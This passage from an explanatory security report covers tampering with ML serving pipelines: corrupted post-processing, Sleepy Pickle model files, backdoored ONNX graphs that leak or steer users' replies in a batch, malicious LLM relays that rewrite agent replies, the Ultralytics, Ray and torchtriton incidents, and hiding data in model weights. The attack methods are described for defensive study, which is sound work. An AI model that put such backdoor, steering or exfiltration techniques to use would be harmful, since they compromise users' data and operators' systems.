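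## Corrupted post-processing and misdirected responses

Even when our classifier's model scores a photograph correctly, the user can get a wrong answer, because ordinary code processes the scores before the service replies. For example, the service finds the position of the highest score and looks up that position in a list of 1,000 category names. If someone replaces the list with a copy in which golden retriever and Labrador are swapped, the service mislabels both breeds, although the weights and scores are correct.

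| What the attacker replaces | What happens to a correct result |
|---|---|
| The list of category names | Some labels trade places |
| The settings file with the threshold | Doubtful answers go out, or good ones become "not sure" |
| The output filter | Users get replies that the operator meant to block |
| The code that formats the reply | Users get extra text, such as a link |
| The code that matches results to requests | One user gets another user's reply |

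None of these changes requires much knowledge of machine learning. A malicious runtime extension like AiSpy can also change scores after the model has run, but editing a list of names takes only write access to a text file.

### The same scores under two thresholds

A hypothetical bank uses a model that gives every card payment a fraud score from 0 to 1. The bank blocks payments that score 0.80 or more. On a typical day it handles 100,000 payments, 500 of them fraudulent.

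| Score | Fraudulent payments | Genuine payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 200 | 50 |
| From 0.80 up to 0.95 | 230 | 350 |
| Under 0.80 | 70 | 99,100 |

Someone then replaces the settings file with a copy that sets the threshold to 0.95. The model gives every payment the same score as before, but the bank now makes different decisions.

| Daily result | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
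| Frauds blocked | 430 | 200 |
| Frauds missed | 70 | 300 |
| Genuine payments blocked (false alarms) | 400 | 50 |
| All payments blocked | 830 | 250 |
| Correct decisions | 99.53% | 99.65% |

The bank misses more than four times as many frauds. If the average fraud is worth $200, the change costs $46,000 a day. Yet the share of correct decisions goes up, because the new threshold prevents 350 false alarms and lets through only 230 more frauds.

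Tests of the model alone would show no change. Engineers often judge a fraud model by how likely it is to score a random fraudulent payment above a random genuine one. This probability depends only on the scores, so the threshold can't affect it.

Customers would have little reason to complain either, since the bank would refuse fewer of their payments. The clearest sign is the drop in blocked payments from 830 to 250 a day, but a bank that tracked this number might mistake the drop for good news. If the bank missed or misread the drop, the first warning would probably come from cardholders disputing charges, perhaps weeks later.

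An engineer who found a threshold of 0.95 in the settings file couldn't tell from the number alone that anyone had tampered with it, because a bank that worried more about annoying its customers might well choose 0.95 itself. The engineer would need a record of who changed the threshold and why.

Cruder changes are much easier to notice. A substitute that reversed the rule and blocked every payment scoring under 0.80 would stop 99,170 payments a day, and the bank would know within minutes.

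### Model files that replace functions

An attacker can also change how inputs and outputs are handled through a pickle model file, which can run code when opened. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, a June 2024 report by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes three demonstrations of this technique, which is called Sleepy Pickle.

In one demonstration, the code in the file stole users' data by replacing the function that runs the model with a version that also kept a copy of what users sent. When someone submitted a document containing a secret word, the reply included everything the function had stored. The data left through the app's normal public interface, so a firewall that looks for unusual connections would have found none.

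Another demonstration targeted apps that summarize web pages. The replacement function added a malicious link to each summary, and a user who trusted the app might well click it.

The third attack changed a small part of the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, to make it output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. It was therefore a backdoor in the model rather than corrupted post-processing. The added code increased the file size by less than 0.1 percent. It also checked the computer's time zone before acting, which shows how an attacker could limit the damage to one region.

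Trail of Bits gives no success rates for these demonstrations. The firm argues that a static comparison can't detect the changes, because they exist only in the running program's memory. This is true of the loaded model, but an operator with a trusted fingerprint of the genuine file would see that the contaminated file on disk is different. The firm's stronger point is that the code can be in any pickle file the program loads, not just the model file, so an operator would have to check all of them.

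### What has changed since 2024

PyTorch made this attack harder in version 2.6, where its standard loading function accepts only weights and a short list of approved functions unless the user turns the protection off. mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum that cites the ByteDance intern's alleged use of model files as an example of the danger.

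Hugging Face introduced a safer format called Safetensors in 2022. A Safetensors file contains a description of the weights followed by their values, so it has no code to run. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), it is now the default format for sharing models on the site. Its developers are also working with the PyTorch team to make it available inside PyTorch.

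Pickle is still common, however. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of them contained a pickle model, and users downloaded these repositories 2.1 billion times a month. That figure overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered Safetensors, and many users may have loaded the safer file. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle.

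PyTorch's restricted loader does not work with every model. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4 percent) had at least one model the loader would reject. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the restriction off so that their models would keep working.

Users of such models depend on scanners that look for dangerous code, but these scanners have large gaps. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, identified 22 ways that five machine-learning frameworks load pickle data, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. Old software is also a problem. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, part of Hugging Face's Transformers library could run code from a malicious file when used with PyTorch versions before 2.6. That part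 is used to train models, so a service that only answers requests would normally not use it.

A safe format for weights also does not protect the files around them. An attacker could replace the bank's threshold or our classifier's list of names just as easily if both services used Safetensors.

### Mixing up users in a batch

The ONNX format gives an attacker less freedom than pickle does, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had abused it. But an ONNX file stores the model's weights and its computation graph, which is the full set of operations that turn an input into an output. An attacker can add operations to this graph.

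Küchler and colleagues broke the separation between users whose requests share a batch by adding operations to the model's computation graph. The attack does not change any separate post-processing software. In their scenario, the server groups the requests correctly and sends each row of the output to the right user. The effect still resembles a misdirected response, because that row may contain, or depend on, another user's data.

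The altered graph checks whether the attacker's request contains a secret signal. If it does, the graph moves numbers from one user's row to another's. Otherwise, the model works normally. Three versions have been described.

| Attack | What happens in the batch | What the attacker can read or control |
|---|---|---|
| Set | The attacker's output overwrites the victim's | Controls the victim's reply |
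| Get | The attacker's row receives a copy of the victim's output | Reads the victim's reply, which the victim also gets unchanged |
| Steer | The model's internal numbers shift in a chosen direction | Influences the victim's reply and can expose both the reply and the question |

If our classifier ran an altered model on a batch of eight photographs, a get attack would give the attacker another user's 1,000 scores, which reveal what was in that user's photograph but not the photograph itself. With a language model, the attacker would get the reply meant for the victim, which may reveal much of the question. Neither the set nor the get attack can recover the question directly, because the added operations run after the model has processed it.

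The steer attack gets around this by making the model repeat the question in its reply. It relies on earlier research showing that some kinds of behavior, such as refusing a request, correspond to directions in a model's internal numbers. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents a piece of text at some layer and *r* is the direction for refusal, replacing *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *r*

makes the model more likely to refuse, even when the request is harmless.

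Küchler and colleagues tested steering on three fairly small language models: Gemma-2B from Google, Qwen2-VL-2B from Alibaba and Apertus-8B from a group of Swiss institutions. For each goal, they tried seven choices of layer. The table shows the range of success rates across those choices, with the unaltered model's rate in brackets.

| Goal | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
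| Repeat the user's question | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| Ask for context, then repeat the question | 59–93% (8%) | 86–99% (6%) | 63–95% (5%) |
| Refuse to help | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

An attacker could try every layer and keep the best one, so the upper figures matter most. They may be slightly too high, since the best of seven results is likely to have benefited from chance. The refusal test was also crude because it counted any reply containing the word "sorry", which is why the unaltered Qwen model scored 29 percent. Repeating a question in the victim's reply does not by itself send it to the attacker, who would presumably need something like the get attack as well.

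The researchers describe the set and get attacks as 100 percent effective by definition, because the graph copies numbers once it detects the signal, but they did not test either attack experimentally. The figure also doesn't account for the difficulty of getting into the right row, since their published example assumes that the attacker and the victim occupy particular rows. If a server put eight requests in random order, the attacker would land in the expected row only one time in eight, though the attacker could try again. Because continuous batching changes the batch between tokens, the attacker might also receive pieces of several people's replies.

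Küchler and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker also cannot choose who shares the batch. The attack is therefore better suited to eavesdropping on whoever is in the batch than to spying on a particular person.

The added operations would be very hard to find by eye. Gemma-2B's graph has more than 4,000 operations, and the set and get attacks together add 19. The 5.7-gigabyte file grows by 8 kilobytes. The researchers think the main risk comes from third parties who convert popular models to ONNX or publish their own adjusted versions, because few people examine these models closely.

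### Leaks between users that nobody intended

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that works out from a model's graph whether one user's input can affect another user's output. In 2025 they ran it on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 public Hugging Face repositories. It proved that 361 files kept users separate and found leaks in 269. The remaining 1,050 fall into neither group. The program can only analyze a model if the sizes of all the model's tensors are known in advance and the program has a rule for every operation. Many files don't meet these conditions.

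These are counts of files, and some models appear in two versions, so the counts don't show what share of all models leak. The proofs also hold only for the input sizes the researchers tested.

The leaks were not backdoors. They came from dynamic quantization, a common way to speed up a model by rounding its internal fractions to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The software first finds the smallest and largest values it has to represent, then sets the size of each step:

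step = (largest − smallest) / 255

The affected models found the smallest and largest values across the whole batch. Suppose one user's values run from −1 to 1. If the model processes that user's request alone, the rounding step is about 0.008 and the value 0.50 becomes 0.502. If another request in the batch contains the value 9, the range becomes −1 to 9, the step grows to about 0.039, and the first user's 0.50 becomes 0.510.

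A difference that small would rarely change an answer, though it could push a score already near a threshold across it. Küchler and colleagues say the leak may be difficult to exploit. Even so, a user's result can depend on who else sent a request at that moment. The researchers add that earlier studies found a similar unintended leak in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to one of several specialized parts. That leak could reveal other users' data, though inefficiently.

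In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible. The company later found that the bug might also have exposed payment-related information of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Nobody had tampered with the library, and the model played no part, but the incident shows that a single faulty component can send private data to the wrong users.

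### Real cases of tampering

There seems to be no documented case in which an attacker replaced the threshold, label list or output filter of a model-serving pipeline, or secretly swapped replies between users in a batch. The closest real cases involve an email tool for AI assistants and services that resell access to language models.

The email tool was postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It let an AI assistant send messages through Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which used its name without permission. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address controlled by the package's developer.

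This meets the definition of a substitution because users who updated the package expected another working release. The corruption also happened after the model had finished. The assistant wrote the right message and the right person received it, so neither had reason to suspect a problem. However, the package ran alongside the user's assistant, not on the server that ran the model.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi, the security firm that discovered the hidden copies, estimated that the package was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organizations. Koi based this on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess at how many led to regular use. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads and said the package was uploaded on September 15, 2025, the same month the story broke. The package had been public for about two weeks at most, and some of the downloads probably came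 from automated systems.

Services that resell access to language models, known as routers or relays, pass a customer's request to a model provider and return the reply. A relay has to read both to do this, so it can rewrite a correct reply before the customer receives it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 such services and found that one of the 28 paid services and eight of the 400 free ones inserted malicious code. They also found two that used triggers to make their attacks harder to detect.

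These relays tampered with real replies, but most such cases are not substitutions, because a relay that its owner set up to cheat customers has not replaced anything. LiteLLM is also relay software, and a contaminated version could rewrite replies in the same way, although the attackers in both 2026 incidents are known only to have targeted credentials and other data.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found no confirmed cases of inserted content in 3,332 replies. This does not contradict the larger study of 428 relays. Even if 2.1 percent of all relays inserted code, as in that sample, a random group of 20 would contain none of them about 65 percent of the time. The larger study also used agents with tools and credentials, while Wu and colleagues sent harmless, separate requests, which would not have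 triggered an attack that waits for a password or a tool.

Wu and colleagues did find other irregularities. Four relays returned tool calls, which instruct the customer's software to do something, even though the requests had forbidden them. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. A relay might have added its own instructions to the prompt or misreported the count, and the customer cannot tell which. The researchers could confirm from their account balance that one of the five had charged them for the extra tokens.

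A customer might notice little if a relay rewrote a reply. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a single field in replies to AI agents that were fixing real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. In 69 percent of cases, the resulting code passed the project's public tests but failed a hidden security check. On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7 percent of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the security weakness. That figure is high largely because the tests check whether a program works, not whether it is secure.

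The method also worked outside programming. In a set of general agent tasks, the altered field made the agent do what the attacker wanted and still complete the user's task in 89.1 percent of cases. Luo and colleagues propose that model providers sign the parts of a reply that an agent acts on, so that the customer's software can reject anything a relay has changed. Their version rejected every altered reply in tests, but it protects customers only if providers agree to sign.

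## Hidden cryptocurrency mining

A compromised copy of Pillow could resize every photograph correctly and leave our classifier's outputs unchanged while using its processors to mine cryptocurrency for an attacker. The attacker would not need to know anything about the model.

### What a miner computes

A cryptocurrency keeps its payments in a public record, and miners compete to add the next block of payments to it. A miner combines the block with an arbitrary number *n* and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The miner wins the block if

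hash(block, *n*) < target

and otherwise tries another *n*. If the target is so low that one hash in a million succeeds, a win takes a million attempts on average. The network adjusts the target so that blocks arrive at a steady rate, however many machines take part.

The winner receives new coins. A single machine might wait years to win, so most miners join a pool, which shares its winnings according to how much work each member did.

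A cryptocurrency's hash function determines which hardware earns the most from mining it. Monero's function requires running short random programs that need about 2 gigabytes of memory, which suits the flexible cores of an ordinary processor (CPU) better than the simpler cores of a graphics processor (GPU). Ethereum's function mostly read from a table of several gigabytes, which favored GPUs because they read memory much faster than CPUs. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. Monero hides who pays whom, which makes stolen income harder to trace. All the attacks below used XMRig, an open-source mining program that many people run legitimately.

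Machine-learning workloads need a lot of computing power, as Chierici (2021) notes in *Detecting new crypto-mining attack targeting Kubeflow and TensorFlow*, so the clusters that run them have many CPUs and GPUs. The clusters also run at high load for days at a time, so another heavy job is less noticeable than it would be on an office computer.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python package for detecting objects in images with YOLO models. It built its releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build and release system. One automated job tidied up code changes that outsiders proposed, and it had access to the project's credentials even when an outsider's proposal started it. The job also inserted the proposer's branch name into a command without treating it as plain text, so any commands in the branch name would run.

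According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), Adnan Khan had reported this kind of flaw in August. The maintainers fixed it the same day, but an update ten days later brought it back.

On December 4 an account called openimbot submitted two proposals whose branch names contained commands. In *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, a conference talk, Woodruff (2025) says the attacker took the job's own token, the access token of the project's bot account, an old token for publishing to PyPI, and a token for the build cache. The build cache keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them, and jobs on different branches could overwrite each other's entries. The attacker put contaminated files in the cache, and the release job used them. Woodruff thinks the attacker probably also controlled the bot, which started the release after someone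 had removed a rule that allowed only Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, to start one.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| December 4, 20:51 | Version 8.3.41 appears on PyPI |
| 23:46 | A user of Google Colab, a service for running Python in a browser, reports that Google blocked their account for mining |
| December 5, 05:34 | A user reports that the package on PyPI differs from the code on GitHub |
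| 07:50 | Another user reports 100 percent processor use |
| 09:15 | Version 8.3.41 disappears from PyPI |
| 12:47 to 13:47 | Version 8.3.42 is available |
| December 7, 01:41 | Version 8.3.45 appears |
| 02:27 | Version 8.3.46 appears |
| 10:09 | Both versions have disappeared |

The malicious code in Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 ran when a program created a YOLO model. It downloaded a build of the cryptocurrency miner XMRig that suited the machine and started it in the background. The model still worked, so the altered package fully substituted for the original. The team behind ComfyUI, an image-generation program with popular add-ons that depend on Ultralytics, found that the code fetched the miner only on Linux and Mac, and concluded that the attacker was probably targeting servers.

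Google's abuse detection gave an early sign of the miner when it blocked a user less than three hours after the release, mistaking a victim for the culprit. Processor spikes also helped to expose the miner, but the report of 100 percent processor use came eleven hours after the release.

Version 8.3.42 was meant to fix the problem, but it contained the same injected code because the maintainers had not properly located the source, according to the security firm ReversingLabs. Jocher had started that release himself. He then wrote that the injection seemed to be in "the pypi deployment workflow itself", as TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports, and the company stopped automatic releases. Version 8.3.43, published later that day, was clean.

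PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how signed build records showed that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come from the project's normal release process, so the malicious code had to be in the source or enter during the build. Jocher's security notice nevertheless called the attack sophisticated and said it had bypassed this signing. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) quotes Woodruff's correction that the signatures were valid and that the attacker had used a ready-made script against a publicly known weakness. A valid build record identifies the process that built a package but can't show that everything in the cache was clean.

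The maintainers repaired the build system but left the old PyPI token active. The attacker used it to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, and neither had a build record or any matching change in the source code. Version 8.3.46 installed a miner on Linux. Version 8.3.45 instead copied the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, and sent them and a list of the files in the current folder to an outside website.

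### Kubeflow and Ray

In the 2021 Kubeflow attack, cryptocurrency miners ran inside official TensorFlow images. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) had described an earlier campaign that reached tens of clusters through dashboards open to the internet. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reports that attackers again used exposed dashboards at the end of May 2021, this time to create machine-learning jobs that ran the miners. The attackers hit many clusters at the same moment, so Weizman concludes that they had scanned for targets beforehand.

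One container in each attack checked which processors were available. At least two others then mined cryptocurrency, one with XMRig on the CPU and one with Ethminer on the GPU. The genuine images included the software needed to use the GPU, and TensorFlow would not look out of place on a machine-learning cluster.

Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python work over many machines, lets anyone who can reach its job interface over the network run code on the cluster without a password. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, says this is intended because Ray is meant for closed networks, but many operators expose it to the internet. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign against such clusters from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which already contained miners or remote-control programs.

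Oligo's researchers found a new group mining cryptocurrency in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attackers submitted a job through the open interface, then used Ray's scheduler to run the miner on every machine in the cluster. Their scripts also shut down miners that rival groups had installed. On November 5, GitLab removed the account that supplied the malicious code, and the attackers reappeared on GitHub five days later. After GitHub blocked them on November 17, they had a new account within two hours.

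Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion of the rest were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

| Attack | Way in | Was a component substituted? | Evidence of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow, 2021 | Exposed dashboards | No | None in Weizman's account |
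| Ray, 2023–2024 | Open job interface | No | Attackers copied password hashes |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Contaminated releases on PyPI | Yes | 8.3.45 sent out environment variables |
| Ray, 2025 | Open job interface | No | Attackers took database credentials |

The Ray attackers gave their miner a file name that resembled Python's, but they added a program rather than replacing an existing one. A Ray intrusion could still lead to a substitution elsewhere. Oligo Security found compromised machines holding Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker overwrite the owner's published models.

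### Income and costs

The cost of the stolen computing time is easier to establish than the attacker's income. Oligo Security priced one GPU machine from Amazon at up to $858,480 a year in 2024, or about $2,350 a day. Lumelsky and Elbaz put a single A100, a GPU the 2025 attackers looked for, at $3 to $4 an hour, or $72 to $96 a day. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. That is roughly $8 per machine per day, so most of the machines were probably ordinary.

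Lumelsky and Elbaz mention regular payouts and first place in a pool of more than 100 miners. The earlier attackers had ranked 148th out of 3,216 in another pool. These ranks do not measure income, and many of the other members may be hobbyists with one computer.

A miner's expected daily income is its share of the network's work multiplied by the value of the coins paid out:

income = (*h*/*H*) × *R* × *P*

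Here *h* is the machine's speed, *H* is the speed of the whole network, *R* is the number of new coins per day and *P* is the price of a coin. Monero issues 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 432 a day. Suppose that a machine that rents for $8 a day computes 3,000 hashes a second, the network computes 5 billion and a coin is worth $300. The machine then earns about 8 cents a day, roughly a hundredth of its rent. A thousand such machines would bring the attacker about $78 a day and cost the victim about $8,000, so the mining is profitable only because the victim pays the rent. The speeds and the price are assumptions, but doubling or halving any of them would still leave a wide gap.

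The victim's loss can differ from the rental price of the machines. If the operator rents them around the clock, its bill stays the same, but it loses the work the machines could have done. If the service adds machines automatically, the miner can raise the bill directly. An operator that owns its hardware pays for extra electricity. Oligo Security estimated that the computing power possibly compromised in the first Ray campaign was worth almost a billion dollars, enough to rent about 1,165 of Amazon's most expensive machines for a year. That estimate covers all the computing power the attackers could reach, and the victims probably lost much less.

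Delays can cost more than electricity. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per second and a server can handle *μ* per second, the average response time is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) seconds by a standard queueing formula. If our classifier can handle ten photographs a second and receives six, its average response time is 0.25 seconds.

| Share of the processor taken by the miner | Photographs the server can handle per second | Average response time |
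|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.25 seconds |
| 10% | 9 | 0.33 seconds |
| 20% | 8 | 0.50 seconds |
| 30% | 7 | 1 second |
| 40% | 6 | Keeps growing |

A miner that uses 30 percent of the processor makes users wait four times as long. The effect would be smaller on a lightly loaded server, or if the model ran on a GPU and the miner used only the CPU.

Training can suffer even more, because the machines in a large training job usually wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. If a miner cuts the speed of one machine out of 64 by 30 percent, the whole job takes about 1.4 times as long (1/0.7). A ten-day run would take more than 14 days, and the other 63 machines would sit idle for much of the extra time.

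The 2025 attackers limited themselves to about 60 percent of a cluster's processors so that the victim's work could continue. An operator that normally used less than 40 percent of the cluster might not notice any delay. If the operator normally used all of it, jobs could take up to 2.5 times as long.

### Is mining the mild outcome?

Woodruff called the Ultralytics attacker's choice of a miner "relatively harmless and noisy", and said the project had been very lucky. A miner earns money only by using the processor, which makes it easier to notice than a stolen password. The attacker could have put any code into a package with more than 60 million downloads, including code that stayed inactive for months.

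A similar weakness did lead to a worse attack in May 2026. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes how an attacker contaminated the build cache of TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and used the project's release process to steal a GitHub token.

The Ultralytics attack also stole environment variables, through version 8.3.45 of the package. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, read some of the stolen data on the website that received it. The attacker used a free account that stored only the first 100 messages for each operating system. The Linux messages reached this limit in 43 seconds and the Mac messages in 70, so the attacker probably missed most of the data from later victims.

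Each installation sent two messages, so there were about 50 installations per operating system. Schulz and colleagues treat them as 50 separate servers, but the Linux messages came from only 24 internet addresses and the Mac messages from ten, so some machines may have been counted more than once. Of the 50 Linux installations, 44 were build jobs on GitHub. Such jobs often last only a few minutes, which makes them poorly suited to mining, but they tend to hold credentials for publishing software.

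Official records can omit this part of the attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the entry for the incident, describes only mining and rates the harm to confidentiality as "none". It also lists versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, although PyPI counts only the other four as malicious. An operator who had installed 8.3.45 and relied on this entry might remove the package but leave stolen passwords in use.

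The Ray reports need similar care, because attackers did not necessarily take everything they could reach. Wiz writes that the 2025 group stole source code, AI models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers stole database credentials, but say only that they could have stolen models. The pair also found a 240-gigabyte archive of code, models and data that the attackers could reach.

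Several kinds of evidence can help to separate mining from theft.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The exact versions installed, with dates | Whether the machine ran code known to steal data | The package may have downloaded other code |
| Copies of everything the component downloaded | What that code was able to do | The attacker may have changed it since |
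| Network records stored outside the machine | Where data went, and how much | Small thefts are hard to see |
| Records of how each credential was used afterwards | That somebody stole and used it | A thief may wait, or sell it |

The 2025 Ray attackers could change their code at any time, and infected machines fetched the current version every 15 minutes. A saved copy is therefore weak evidence of what ran a day earlier. Network records would probably reveal the theft of a large archive, since sending 240 gigabytes at one gigabit per second takes about 32 minutes. The theft of a database password would be harder to detect, because a password fits into a message no larger than those a miner regularly sends to its pool, and the 2025 miners encrypted that traffic.

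Proving a theft is therefore much easier than ruling one out. An operator without these records has to assume that the attacker has every credential the malicious code could read. Khan advised Ultralytics to assume this and was shocked that the company had not replaced all its credentials immediately. The attacker used the forgotten PyPI token about 36 hours after version 8.3.42 disappeared.

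## Theft of training data and other secrets

What a thief can take depends on where the altered component runs and what else that machine can access. An altered version of Pillow on our classifier's servers could copy every photograph that users upload, but it could not normally copy the training photographs, because those are stored on other machines.

### Five targets

In a serving-only compromise, the altered component runs on the machines that answer requests but not on those that train the model.

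| Target | What normally handles it | Can a serving-only compromise reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Storage, image decoders and the training program | Usually not, though some common setups allow it |
| Users' requests | The web server, pre-processing, batching and logs | Yes |
| Model weights | The model store, the loading code and the runtime | Yes, on any machine that loads them |
| Training settings | Training scripts, settings files and records of past runs | Rarely, unless someone saved them with the model |
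| Credentials | Environment variables, settings files, notebooks and build systems | Yes, but only those the serving machine holds |

Users' requests and the weights are the most exposed, because the service can't work without them. An altered model can also pass one user's reply to another, as in the batching attack by Küchler and colleagues. MobileNetV2 has about 3.5 million weights, which take up 14 megabytes at four bytes each, so sending a copy over a fast connection would take a fraction of a second. The weights of a large language model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so their transfer is much easier to notice.

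Training settings have usually done their work before serving begins. The AiSpy extension recovered them because it ran during training.

The weights can also reveal some of the training data without any tampering. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* that text-generating models sometimes memorize rare sequences by accident, and they extracted secrets such as credit card numbers from models trained without precautions. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that reconstruct recognizable faces from a face-recognition model. A thief who takes only the weights may therefore get a little of the data, but not a usable copy of the whole collection.

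### How a serving machine can expose training data

The simplest way to steal training data is through shared storage. Suppose our operator keeps the training photographs and the finished model in the same cloud storage account. The server needs to read one model file, but its access key may well open the whole account. Any code in the serving process could then use that key to download the photographs.

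Retraining from logs has a similar effect over time. If the operator saves users' photographs and trains the next model on them, a component that copies requests is also collecting future training data. At 10,000 photographs a day, the component would have 300,000 after a month. Cleaning the logs before training may not remove everything private. Canadian regulators reported in 2026 that sensitive information remained in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite filtering and human review, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*.

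A stolen cloud key is more flexible, because the thief can use it from another machine after the operator has removed the malicious component. Hawkins, who works for IBM's X-Force Red, a team that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, writes in *Becoming the trainer* that machines running training code often hold credentials for other parts of the system in environment variables. These include credentials for data lakes, which are large stores of a company's raw data. The machines may also hold training data, and data scientists sometimes leave passwords in plain text in their notebooks (documents that mix code with its results).

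Theft can lead to a substitution as well as result from one. In one scenario, an attacker finds Amazon cloud keys in a company's public code repository. Read-only access to the storage and the machine-learning platform is enough to download a model. If the keys also allow writing to the storage, the attacker can replace the model file with an altered one that runs code when a server loads it.

### PyTorch's nightly builds, December 2022

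The malicious package torchtriton was built to steal files and credentials. It reached users because it had the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies. PyTorch learned of it at about 16:40 GMT on December 30, 2022, and published a statement the next day. The package affected people who had installed PyTorch's nightly test builds on Linux with pip, Python's standard installer, since December 25. It did not affect the stable releases.

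Installing the package did not start the theft. The malicious program ran only when some code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then collected:

- the names of the machine, the user and the current folder, and the addresses of the machine's name servers
- all environment variables
- two system files, which list known machines and user accounts
- the user's settings for Git, a tool for managing source code
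- the contents of the folder for SSH keys, which let a user log in to other machines without a password
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder

The malware took at most 1,000 files from the home folder and skipped any of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could take at most about 100 megabytes from there. An SSH key is only a few kilobytes, well under the size limit. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is usually several megabytes and would be skipped, but a copy shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels might be only 20 kilobytes. A developer who kept small training pictures as separate files in the home folder could therefore have had up to 1,000 of them stolen, while a collection packed into one large archive would have been skipped.

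All of this describes what the program could do. PyTorch's statement names no victims and does not confirm that any particular file was stolen. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted all the data. That claim implies that the creator did receive some data. Nobody else can check the deletion, so anyone who had run the program had good reason to replace their keys.

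PyTorch replaced the dependency with one named pytorch-triton, registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat, and removed the affected nightly builds from its own index.

### Sending data over the network

The torchtriton program sent out the data it stole through encrypted DNS queries. DNS is the system that turns website names into network addresses, and a query can carry a little information inside the name being looked up. Almost every machine needs DNS, so firewalls that block other outgoing traffic often let DNS queries through.

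The method is slow because a website name can have at most 253 characters, which leaves room for perhaps 150 bytes of stolen data per query. A 3-kilobyte SSH key takes about 20 queries and could easily go unnoticed. The full 100 megabytes would take more than 650,000 queries, which would stand out on a machine that normally makes a few thousand a day. An ordinary encrypted connection can carry far more data, but it creates a large transfer to an unfamiliar address.

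Both methods fail if the machine has no connection to the outside. Some companies train models on isolated machines for this reason. But the finished model eventually leaves the machine and can carry data out with it.

### Hiding training data in a released model

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, first worked out this kind of theft in detail. In their scenario, a company trains a model on private data with somebody else's code, which can't communicate with its author while it runs. After testing the model's accuracy, the company either publishes the model or lets people query it, and the code's author can then recover training data from it. Song and colleagues mention compromised code repositories as one way such code could reach a victim, so a substituted training library could play the same role.

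There is room for the data because a model rarely needs all the precision of its weights. A weight of 0.73418265 works about as well as 0.73418, so the last digits can hold something else. With *N* weights and *b* spare bits in each, the capacity in bytes is

*N* × *b* / 8

A model with 100 million weights and 8 spare bits in each can hold 100 megabytes in those bits, enough for about 5,000 JPEG pictures of 20 kilobytes each. Our classifier has only 3.5 million weights, so it could hold 3.5 megabytes, or about 175 such pictures. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million pictures.

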